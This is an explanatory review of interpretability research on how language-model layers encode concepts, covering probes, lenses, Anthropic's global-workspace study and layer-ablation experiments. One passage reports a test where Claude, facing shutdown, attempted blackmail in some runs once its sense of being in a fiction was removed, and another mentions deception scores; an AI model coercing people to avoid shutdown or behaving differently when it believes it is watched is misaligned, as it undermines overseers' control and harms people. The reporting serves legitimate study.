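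In the larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, relations and analogies peaked twice, in layers 12 to 16 and again in layers 25 to 33. The second peak, at 31% to 41% of the model's depth, is close to where the 3-billion-parameter model has its only peak for relations, so the early peak is the new one. Bogdan guesses that either two hierarchies run in parallel, one for phrases and one for the wider context, or the model returns to its phrase-level results and updates them with information from the rest of the text. Either would mean that the model does not move from simple to abstract in a single progression.

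Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) also found a dip in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, they trained probes to recover the exact token at each position. The probes' accuracy started high, reached its lowest point around the middle layers, partly recovered, and fell again near the end. The loss of token information in the middle layers did not consistently come with better performance on standard tests of sentence meaning. Scores on tests such as classification and retrieval also fell at about 40% to 60% of the depth, while scores for reranking search results were flat and clustering generally improved with depth.

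Probes for grammar, by contrast, do best on the middle layers. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of 337 papers, found 56 probing studies that stated where grammatical information was strongest, and the most common answer was the middle layers. Those studies usually described the information as stronger in those layers, not confined to them, and the review's evidence relies heavily on BERT and English. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) also reports only a partial separation of grammar from meaning in current models. The probes therefore support ascent only as a loose tendency with many exceptions, and they don't show that a model builds the later entries out of the earlier ones.

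### Place, time and truth

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, whose work Lee and colleagues review, used the same method for facts about the world. They probed Llama 2 and Pythia models for the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books. Such a probe outputs a number instead of a class, and its error is the distance from the true value. A place has two coordinates, so a checklist would need either two entries for it or one entry that holds a pair of numbers.

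This alone does not show that the model contains a map. If the probe is trained on cities from every country, it could learn to recognise a city's country and predict that country's centre, which would put most cities roughly in the right place. A stricter test leaves whole countries out of the probe's training data and measures how well it places their cities.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that true and false statements were easiest to separate with a linear boundary in intermediate layers, and later work found linear representations of truthfulness and honesty in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. These results raise a similar problem, because true statements also tend to resemble sentences that occur often in training text. A probe might therefore be detecting familiarity, and it would label "Paris is in France" as true in either case. Testing the probe on obscure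 truths and popular falsehoods would distinguish the two explanations much better than testing it on more sentences about capital cities.

Researchers have since applied the method to more social properties. Lee and colleagues list a 2025 study of liberal and conservative perspectives in three models with about 7 billion parameters each. In that study, probing and steering both worked best in the middle layers, as they did for sycophancy and refusal.

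### What the probe may have learned on its own

The main objection to all these results is that researchers train the probe, so the probe may learn part of the task itself. Given enough labelled examples, a probe that can recognise the words "walked" and "jumped" can memorise that they are past tense, even if the model has no general representation of tense. A probe may also detect something that merely correlates with the feature. For example, a probe for questions may detect only the question mark.

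John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for memorisation in 2019, which they called a control task. The researcher gives every distinct word a random label, so that "walked" might always count as class 3 and "jumped" as class 1, and trains an identical probe on these labels. Since the labels have no linguistic content, the probe can succeed only by memorising words. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

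selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

Li and Subramani found a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection. With an accuracy of 0.95 on the real labels and a selectivity of 0.5, the probe would get 45% of the random labels right, so memorisation could explain much of the result but not all of it. For dictionary words the selectivity was close to zero. They take this to mean that surface correlations drive the high accuracy in early layers. I think it also reflects a limit of the test. Predicting either the real or the random labels only requires recognising the word, so a model that represented word identity perfectly would still have a selectivity near zero.

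They also tried a more flexible probe with two layers. It was usually a little more accurate on dictionary words than the linear probe, but less selective, because the extra capacity raised its accuracy on the random labels by more. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, though they may miss information the model stores in a nonlinear form.

A second check runs the same probe on a model of the same design with random weights. If the score hardly drops, training had little to do with it. The check is necessary because random layers can make many combinations of features readable, as the previous section described. Li and Subramani did something similar when they probed copies of two models saved at different stages of training. Accuracy on inflection was already high in the earliest copies and improved only slightly, so most of the change from training appeared in selectivity, which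 rose quickly over the first few copies.

Control tasks can't show whether a probe relies on a correlate of the property, because random labels have no correlates. Checking for that requires testing the probe on new data where the correlate no longer predicts the property. Bogdan did this with animals and food. He trained a probe on herbivores to predict whether the animal would eat the food, tested it on carnivores, and then did the reverse. A probe that had only learned to answer "yes" for plants would get the carnivores wrong every time. Accuracy was above chance and peaked at layer 10, so the probe had found something about the relation between the animal and the food.

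Because each food's correct answer flips between the two groups, Bogdan first had to standardise the activations with respect to the food examples. The relation was readable once he had adjusted for the food, which is weaker support for the independence claim than if it had been readable without knowing anything else about the text. Inflection comes closer to what the checklist picture requires, since the same weights detect it across many different words. In general, though, training a separate probe for each property shows only that each probe works on the mix of texts in its test set, not that it stays accurate when the other properties vary freely.

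### Readable but unused

All of these checks concern formation, and none of them establishes use.

In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) wrote 48 items of two types in English, Chinese and German. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is to leave. In "John promised Mary to leave", John is to leave, although "Mary" is nearer to the verb. They compared how often a model chose the right person with how often a linear probe could identify that person from the activations on the same items.

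On the "promised" type, a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered correctly 25% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, while the best probe reached 90.3%. A model with 14 billion parameters picked the right paraphrase for 95.8% of the "told" items but only 58.3% of the "promised" ones, while its probe got every item right. The probes did well up to the final layers, so the information was still present there. Lu and colleagues think the models relied more on a shortcut, choosing the nearest noun, than on the information in their activations.

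The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Only 24 items are of the "promised" type. The probe scores are also inflated because they come from the best layer and the best of five combinations of token positions, and the paper calls them a ceiling. Most of those combinations join the vectors from two or three positions, so a probe could have found an answer that no single vector contained. The gap was small in the base version of Gemma-4 E4B, where the best probe reached only 60.4% over all the items, about 4 points above the model's own answers. Still, the choice of layer alone can't easily explain a gap of 65 points in the smallest model.

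The same mismatch appears across the literature. Of 147 probing studies in *The Grammar of Transformers*, 85% reported recovering grammatical information, and the rate was similar for every kind of grammar. But the models themselves did clearly better on some kinds, such as agreement, than on others, such as negation. If probe success measured what models use, it should vary with their performance.

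Interventions can test whether a model uses a feature, but only if the researcher measures the effect on the model's own output. Li and Subramani computed the average difference between the activations of "-ing" forms and past-tense forms and added it to the activation for a word like "jumped". They then measured the effect with their probe instead of the language model's output, and the probe usually classified the word as an "-ing" form. Adding λ copies of a vector *v* changes a linear probe's score by λ × (*w* · *v*), where *w* is the probe's weight vector, so a large enough λ will flip the classification whenever *v* points even slightly in the right direction. The result gives some information about how the activations are arranged, but the probe would classify the word the same way even if no later layer used those activations.

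A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Tenney and colleagues warned that there may be patterns their classifier doesn't find. The wrong label alone can hide a pattern, as happened with the first linear probes for board positions in a model trained on game moves.

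## Translating intermediate layers into words

A probe can find only the property that a researcher trained it to find. If nobody trains one for "spider", probing won't reveal that the model has an entry for spiders. A lens needs no labelled examples. It translates an intermediate activation into a ranked list of tokens from the model's vocabulary, so it can reveal a word the researcher never thought to look for.

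In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic compared three lenses on the company's Claude models. They introduced one of the lenses themselves and used it to test whether the models rely on the concepts it displays.

### Three lenses

The simplest is the logit lens. It takes the activation *h* after some layer and applies the model's last step to it straight away, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

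logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · norm(*h*))

Here *U* is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling that comes before it. The method assumes that every layer stores "spider" in the direction that the unembedding reads at the end. This is roughly true of the last few layers, because they add little to the stream before the unembedding reads it. Earlier layers can use other directions, and the lens then returns meaningless fragments.

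The logit lens can miss a concept that is already in the stream if the concept is stored in a direction that doesn't affect the word's score. Suppose the stream is a vector of two numbers. The unembedding scores "spider" by the first number, but a middle layer stores the concept in the second, so that *h* = (0, 2). The logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. If a later layer adds the second number to the first, the final vector is (2, 2) and "spider" scores 2.

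The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, made of a matrix *A* and a constant vector *b*:

tuned lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · norm(*Ah* + *b*))

Training adjusts *A* and *b* until the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This assumes that the best translation of an activation is whichever best predicts the output, which favours a lens that shows the answer early. In one prompt, the model had to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onward, while the other two lenses showed "Mars" before "red". Gurnee and colleagues found that in the early layers *A* changed almost nothing and *b* accounted for nearly all the difference from the logit lens. Since *b* is the same for every text, the tuned lens's better predictions in those layers come from a good default guess.

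The new method, the Jacobian lens, replaces the trained correction with a measured one. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities, which gives the change in each number of the final vector for a small change in each number of the intermediate one. Gurnee and colleagues computed it for 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each and took the average:

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*), over prompts, positions *t*, and positions *t*′ at or after *t*

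Jacobian lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* · norm(*Jh*))

In the example with two numbers, raising the second by 1 raises both final numbers by 1. *J* therefore turns (0, 2) into (2, 2), and "spider" gets its correct score of 2. The logit lens is the special case in which *J* leaves the vector unchanged.

Averaging over 1,000 unrelated prompts separates an activation's general effect from its effect in one text. For example, strengthening the activation for "spider" in a question about legs may make the word "eight" more likely. Such effects mostly average out, leaving the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, either now or later. The lens assumes that a single linear map can approximate all the remaining layers, and that a direction has much the same effect in most texts.

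Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model has to compute a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these words best in all six, although its lead over the logit lens was small in two. On questions with a hidden step, removing a Jacobian lens direction from the activations disturbed the output about twice as much as removing the matching direction given by either other lens. Yet the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the model, so a lens that predicts the output well can evidently be a poor guide to the steps that lead to it.

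Claude's weights are not public, so results on other models are useful. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, applies two of the lenses to Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The Jacobian lens ranks "Spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, and shows "legs" and "claws" in later layers. This is a readout from one prompt, without any intervention, so it is limited evidence of how often the method works.

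Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes an independent replication by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic announced an open-source version of the method and an online demonstration for open-weight models, so other researchers can run it too.

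### Noise, concepts, next word

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the key tests on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. They numbered the layers from 0 to 100 by percentage of the model's depth.

The lens returned mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. From about 38% to 92% of the depth, it returned abstract concepts, many of which were not in the text and were not about to be written. In the last few layers, it returned the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle range a workspace, after a theory of conscious access in the brain, but take no position on subjective experience.

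In one test, the model had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. It output only the copied sentence, but at the token "ook" in "crookedly", intermediate layers gave words such as "fruit", "thinking" and "imagery", and "orange" ranked first across a range of layers. The final layers gave "edly", the token needed to finish the word.

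Four statistics changed at about the same depths:

- how often the top tokens on the list included the model's actual next token;
- how sharply the scores peaked on a few tokens;
- how long the same word stayed at the top from one position to the next;
- how many dimensions the lens's directions spread over.

In some models the change was more gradual, and Gurnee and colleagues say that sampling only 25 layers makes the change look sharper than it is. All four statistics depend on the lens, so they can't establish whether the boundary exists in the model or is an artifact of the lens.

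Another experiment located the boundary without using the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit …", Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of the last word with a mixture of two countries:

mixed embedding = (1 − α) × country B + α × country A

Gurnee and colleagues then measured where each layer's activation lay on the line between its values for pure B and pure A. In the early layers, the position moved smoothly with α. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, it stayed close to one end until α reached a threshold, then switched to the other. Even with the most ambiguous mixture, most individual sentences ended up near one country or the other. Two neuroscientists, Dehaene and Naccache, had complained that a draft of the study did not establish this all-or-none behaviour, and Gurnee and colleagues later added analyses of it.

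An entry that starts out graded can therefore become close to on/off in later layers, at least when two countries compete for one position. Both kinds of value fit the claim of a single strength, but which kind appears seems to depend on the layer. The change is less abrupt than a boundary at 38% of the depth suggests, because the switch sharpened steadily between about 21% and 42%.

The lack of readable words in the early layers is harder to interpret. The first third of the model may hold nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens may fail there because one average map stands in for two thirds of the network. Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The early layers probably do hold some information, since Bogdan's probes on a Llama model detected the properties of single objects best within the first quarter of its layers. An early layer may well encode that an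 apple is edible without yet making the model more likely to produce the word "edible".

### A sum in three steps

To answer the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the model has to add 4 and 17 to get 21, double that to get 42, and add 7 to get 49. Opus 4.5 answers 49 without writing down any intermediate steps.

The lens showed none of the three numbers in the first third of the model. All three then rose in the rankings together until about 71% of the way through the model, where 21 reached first place. 42 reached first place at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. To check these depths, Gurnee and colleagues altered one number at a single layer, using the average difference between activations for different values. Altering 21 changed the answer only at around 71%, altering 42 only at around 79%, and altering 49 only in the last few layers.

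On Sonnet 4.5 they also tested how each number fed into the next. They replaced one concept with another across the upper half of the layers and compared the answers with what arithmetic predicts:

| Replacement | What the later steps should give | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| "doubled" becomes "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top answer |
| 42 becomes 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 became much more likely |
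| 21 becomes 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 became much more likely |
| 4 or 17 becomes another number | a different total | almost none |

In the second and third rows, inserting the same number in different places produces different answers. Later layers therefore operate on a stored 63 in a way that depends on which entry it replaced, so its effect isn't simply to push the model toward saying "63".

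This is much better evidence for ascent than a series of probe scores, because it shows the model building one entry from another. But it doesn't show how the model reached 21. Swapping 4 or 17 had no effect, so the model seems to have computed 21 from information that the lens couldn't detect. The numbers also appear in the order of the calculation, which is unrelated to abstraction here because 42 is no more abstract than 21.

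### Swapping one word for another

The replacements in the table are a kind of intervention that Gurnee and colleagues used throughout the study. Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction, given by a row of *UJ*. To swap "spider" for "ant", they put the two directions side by side in a matrix *V*, calculated how strongly each was present, and exchanged the two strengths:

*c* = *V*⁺*h*

new *h* = *h* + *V*(*c* with its two entries exchanged − *c*)

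*V*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *V*, which separates the two strengths even when the directions overlap. If "spider" starts with strength 3 and "ant" with 0.5, "ant" ends with 3 and "spider" with 0.5. Everything at right angles to both directions stays the same.

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" does not include the word "spider", and the model answered "8". After the swap, its top answer was "6". Across 50 prompts with a hidden step of this kind, the swap made the matching answer the top one 54% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

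Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the animal before it had computed the number. If the animal swap worked only because the direction for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", so that exchanging animals also exchanges some of the answer, the two swaps should take effect at the same depth.

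A planned word can steer a sentence in the same way. After "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 finished its couplet with "coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" at the start of the line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme also changed to fit the new plan.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lens with ordinary probe directions. They computed a direction for each hidden concept by averaging the activations over several prompts that implied it and subtracting the average for all the concepts. They then split this direction into a readable part, which a sum of up to 25 of the lens's word directions could reproduce, and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance. Over 90 prompts, swapping the readable part alone changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping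 the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when they also held the readable part fixed. A probe can therefore find a genuine representation of a concept even though most of the probe's direction has little direct effect on the answer.

If the readable part works like a checklist, many different operations should be able to use the same entry. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "France" entry for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answers for China. Anthropic argues that if Claude stored a separate copy of the country for each type of question, one edit could have changed at most one of the answers.

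This is a good argument for countries, where 42 of 48 swaps worked. Across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. No number-word swaps worked at normal strength, out of 48 tried, which is puzzling given the sum above. Swaps tended to fail where the lens had barely shown the original concept, so the model may store small numbers in a form that doesn't match their word directions. *J-Space* calls the result meaningful evidence that different operations reuse a concept, but not evidence of perfect control over the answer.

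The model's weights also suggest shared use. In the middle range, the next MLP responded about ten times as strongly to the lens's word directions as to random ones. Its response to the directions that individual neurons write in was about as weak as its response to random ones. But Gurnee and colleagues tested each direction in isolation, and an MLP may respond differently when other features are present.

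### Reporting French while writing Spanish

The experiment most directly relevant to the use claim uses a Spanish passage that doesn't name its language. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 several tasks that depend on the passage's language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the question's tokens.

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
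| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Over eight passages, answers to questions about the language almost always followed the swap, while the last two tasks were largely unaffected. The lens showed "Spanish" at similar rates in all the tasks. When the model continued the passage, its entry for Spanish was readable, but its choice of language didn't depend on it.

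In both kinds of task, attention could have copied the passage's language from its unaltered tokens, which remained in the context. Yet the swap worked only when the model had to name the language, so the two kinds of task must draw on different information, even if both could in principle get it from the same place.

A second experiment used line length. To continue a text with regular line breaks, a model has to track how many characters it has written. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in about the right place while the lens showed no numbers, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the break. When asked how long the line was, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions. With the swap, it answered "65". When the model was asked for the first letter of the count, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". Results over eleven passages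 were similar.

In this experiment, the swap covered every position, which removes the doubt about unaltered tokens. But no numbers appeared during the line-break task, so the swap had little to exchange. The experiment does show that the model can use a count in one form, described in a later section, and produce a readable version only when a question requires one.

The same happens with grammar. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in the past tense and asked it either to predict the next word or to say when the events took place. Its output was consistent with the tense in both cases, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the question was about time. The readable list therefore depends on the task as well as the text. This fits poorly with the list claim, which assumes a definite set of entries that later layers can use for any task.

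It also explains how probes and lenses can disagree. In another test, researchers prompted the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python, or that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense. Such instructions typically raised the property's name in the lens by several standard deviations. A probe for the property, from which the researchers had removed the readable part, stayed within about one standard deviation of its normal value. A sentence that really was in the past tense raised the tense probe by six standard deviations, but "past" remained far down the lens's list. The grammar probes in the previous section may have been measuring this second kind of representation, which a model can use without having a word for it ready.

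### What the model loses without the readable part

Swaps test one concept at a time, so to test the readable part as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at every position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for the ten tokens the model was most likely to output next, so that the removal wouldn't just stop the model from producing text.

The heaviest version of the removal reduced accuracy on questions with a hidden step to almost zero. The model could still classify sentiment, judge whether sentences were grammatical, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage nearly as well as before. Its summaries, translations and sonnets were worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the written steps replaced the hidden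 ones. *J-Space* adds that stronger removals, or removals in later layers, can also damage coherence, so the division between the two groups of tasks is not absolute.

The effect of removing a word also depends on the layer. In one experiment, a sentence hinted at France, and the model was told to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier middle layers left the model able to name it, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different country. Removing it from the later middle layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. The same word apparently helps the model suppress an answer at one depth and produce it at another, so a claim about how the model uses a word has to specify both the task and the layer.

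Some readable entries affect behaviour unrelated to factual questions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional job as an email assistant, in which it learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Early in the prompt, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed these and related entries, the model wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs. The model still refused to blackmail on ethical grounds in most runs, so these entries were only one influence among several.

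Training can change the words the lens shows. In one example, a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, an overdose, and added that the pain was gone. While the finished model was still processing the message, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous". For the version from before assistant training, the lens showed "pain" and "now" at the same token, although that version's eventual reply was similar.

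Gurnee and colleagues also trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on principles such as honesty whenever someone interrupted it to ask. They then tested it without interruptions, on summaries of work in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and ethical words became more common in the lens. Removing 176 of those words raised the score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. In a second deception test, removing ethical words reversed only part of the improvement and also made the original model worse. These words seem to account for nearly all of the training's effect in the first test and some of it in the second.

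### How long the list is

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many entries are active at once by rebuilding each activation from the lens's word directions, adding one at a time until the next helped less than a random direction would. In the middle layers they typically stopped at about 25. Together these directions explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained, so the words describe only a small component of the vector. *J-Space* points out that a share of variance is not a share of information, so this result doesn't mean that 90% of the model's information is unreadable.

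Even 25 is probably too high a count of ideas. Dehaene and colleagues note that several tokens may describe different aspects of the same object or scene, and that the contents might be better understood as a single context than as dozens of separate items.

Experiments with word lists support them. When the model read unrelated words, the lens showed about six at a time across the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared after it had read only the first few. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words. "Whale" on the readout may therefore mean only that the topic is animals. An observer can't interpret that entry without looking at the others, which counts against independence.

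Some tasks also compete for limited capacity. When the model was asked to think about fruit and farm animals while copying a sentence, both topics appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance. But when it was asked to think about fruit and calculate 3² − 2, the two almost never appeared at the same token, and the answer appeared in 72% of trials instead of 95%.

### Ideas without a word of their own

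The lens has one direction for each token, so it handles expressions that span several tokens badly. "Blackmail" comes out as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built directions for about 12,700 common words by averaging activations from passages that stop just before the word. Swapping the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the nationality in the model's answer from Russian to German, while swapping the directions for the first token of each name did not. But the new directions sometimes showed the answer too early, as the tuned lens does. Researchers also have to choose the vocabulary in advance, which removes some of the lens's advantage over probes.

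Gurnee and colleagues couldn't make sense of some readouts, even in the middle layers. They don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or real content they failed to recognise. They also haven't identified the mechanism that determines which information becomes readable.

A ranked list also leaves out how its words relate to one another. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a text about one spider with eight legs or from one about eight spiders on the legs of a table.

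## Removing, reordering and repeating layers

A lens can translate a layer's output, but the model might do just as well without that layer. To check, researchers take a trained model and delete a layer, swap it with its neighbour, run several layers in parallel, or run one layer repeatedly, usually without retraining. Then they measure how much worse the model predicts.

### What each change removes

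Take two neighbouring layers, and write *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) for what each adds to the residual stream when it reads the vector *x*. The possible arrangements give these results:

normal order: *x* + *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x* + *f*(*x*))

*f* deleted: *x* + *g*(*x*)

swapped: *x* + *g*(*x*) + *f*(*x* + *g*(*x*))

in parallel: *x* + *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)

If neither layer uses what the other writes, the normal, swapped and parallel versions give identical results. The vectors from the first section provide an example where one layer does depend on the other. Suppose that *x* is (1.2, 1.6, 3.0), with a Spanish reading of 2.0 and a question reading of 0. Layer *f* raises the question reading to 1.0, and layer *g* contains the neuron that fires when the two readings add up to more than 2.5. In the normal order they add up to 3.0, so *g* writes the entry "question in Spanish". In the swapped order, *g*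 runs before *f* has raised the question reading, so the sum is only 2.0 and *g* writes nothing.

If layers worked like a strict assembly line, each could use only the output of the layer before it, so deleting or swapping any of them would ruin the work of every later layer. In the checklist picture, entries stay in the stream, so a layer can build on something written much earlier. Deleting a layer should then remove only that layer's entries and whatever later layers build from them.

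Like transformers, some image-recognition networks add each layer's output to its input. In 2016 Veit and co-authors found that these networks still worked after a layer was removed, while networks without the addition did not. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, repeated the test on transformers, apparently for the first time. They found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other barely raised the perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text.

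### Four stages from single deletions

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2), with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted one layer or swapped two, then checked how often the model's most likely next token stayed the same. The models generally retained 72–95% of their top-choice accuracy, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

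Changing the first layer severely damaged every model's predictions, spreading the probability over a great many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did about as much damage in some models but made little difference in GPT-2. Lad and colleagues combined these results with several other measurements and proposed four stages.

Lad and colleagues call the opening stage detokenization. Attention in the early layers favours nearby tokens, which lets the model join the pieces of a word or name. In Pythia 2.8B, for example, one head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces of words like "shenanigans" to the last piece. They treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding, which would explain why the model fails without it.

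The next stage is feature engineering. A probe that predicts whether "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences performs best in the middle layers, although the logit lens does not yet show a clear top prediction for the next token there.

The likely next tokens emerge from about the midpoint of the model onward, in the stage called prediction ensembling. The MLPs in these layers contain more "prediction neurons", whose output vectors strongly raise the scores of a few tokens. Lad and colleagues trained probes on such neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on groups of neurons did better than a probe on any single neuron, as you would expect if the model combines many weak predictions.

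In the last stage, residual sharpening, "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of unlikely tokens, outnumber prediction neurons. Running each layer of a five-layer block twice made the final prediction more confident if the block came from the second half of the model. Repeating layers 80–90% of the way through the model also improved results on standard tests.

Deleting and swapping layers distinguishes only the ends of the network from its middle. The boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling is based on probes, the logit lens and counts of neurons, so it depends partly on the weaknesses of those methods. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

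### Rearranging the whole middle

Removing one layer out of 24 is a mild test. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged much longer stretches of layers, mainly in Llama 2 7B (32 layers) and BERT-Large (24 layers). They left the first and last few layers unchanged and measured performance on tests of common sense, science, word prediction and mathematics.

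| Change to the middle layers | Effect on average performance |
|---|---|
| Replace each with a copy of the centre layer | By far the worst, and soon no better than guessing |
| Skip them | Gradual decline |
| Run them in parallel and average the results | Less damage than skipping |
| Run them in reverse order | Less damage than parallel |
| Run them in random order | Less damage than reversing |
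| Run them in parallel and feed the average back in several times | Among the least damaging, and the best variant for Llama 2 7B |

Sun and colleagues compare the layers to painters who pass along a canvas, each adding a few strokes. The painters share a way of reading the canvas, so they can work in an unusual order, but they aren't interchangeable. If one painter takes the place of a dozen and adds the same wheels each time, the later painters receive a canvas unlike any they have worked on. Measurements of the activations fit this explanation, since repeating the centre layer pushed the activations steadily away from their normal range and skipping layers did not.

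The result of feeding the average back in has two possible explanations. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers contribute only after others have prepared the input, so a second pass lets them contribute. But averaging also shrinks every contribution. Each of ten parallel layers returns *x* plus its own addition, so the average contains only a tenth of each addition, and it would take about ten passes to restore them to full size. The best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, as this simpler explanation predicts.

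Order mattered much more for some tasks than for others. Scores on mathematical word problems fell fastest under most of the changes, followed by scores on science questions. In one problem about the cost of three sets of clothes, the parallel version of Llama 2 set up the right calculations but made arithmetic errors, giving 142 for 42 × 3. Sun and colleagues take this difference between tasks as a sign that some reasoning within a single pass depends on the order of layers.

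That seems likely, though the comparison is not entirely fair. To solve a word problem, the model has to write a long answer without a serious mistake, whereas on a common-sense test it only has to pick the best of several endings. A model that gets 2% of tokens wrong has a 13% chance of writing 100 tokens without an error. The length of the answers could therefore explain part of the steep decline.

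### A giant vector at the start of the text

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) divide the layers differently, into mixing, compression and refinement. Their scheme depends on what happens in many models to a special marker that the software usually puts before the text. Within the first few layers, the marker's vector grows very long, often to a thousand or more times its earlier length. Many heads then direct most of their attention to the marker, which has almost nothing for them to copy, so they are effectively switched off.

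Before this happens, the early layers mix information widely between positions. The compression stage follows and lasts for many layers. In the last layers, the marker's vector shrinks again and attention shifts to nearby tokens as the model forms its final prediction.

"Compression" has a specific meaning here. Stack the vectors from all positions into one table, and find the direction that accounts for the largest share *p* of their total squared length. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that

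*p* ≥ (*c* + α) / (*c* + 1)

where *c* is the squared length of the marker's vector divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the others line up with it. If the marker's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 100 others, *c* is 1,000² / 100 = 10,000. The share is then at least 99.99%, even if α is zero.

They tested the cause in Llama 3 8B by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the marker. The marker's vector stayed at a normal length, the heads no longer attended heavily to it, and the compression disappeared. This is good evidence that one mechanism produces both effects. But this kind of compression reveals little about the other tokens, because the marker could make the table look compressed even if the vector at "la" held as many features as before.

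Not every transformer has a compression stage, either. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) found no clear one in models with gated attention. These models can turn down a head's output directly, so they have less need for a marker that keeps heads idle.

### Where the schemes draw their lines

| Scheme | Opening stage ends | Boundary near the midpoint | Closing stage begins |
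|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | after the first few layers | yes, where predictions begin to form | roughly the last 10% |
| Sun and colleagues (Llama 2 13B) | at 10% of the depth | none | at 95% or later |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | at up to 20% | none | at about 85% |

All the schemes separate the ends of the model from the middle, but they differ in how much of the model they assign to each end and whether they split the middle into two stages. Much of this difference comes from what the researchers measured. Sun and colleagues grouped layers whose activations point in similar directions, and a model could start to give higher probability to particular next words without much change in those directions. The Jacobian lens gave boundaries at about 38% and 92%, which match none of the rows. A statement like "the concepts are in the middle layers" is therefore incomplete without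 the method used to divide the layers.

### Does the second half build anything new?

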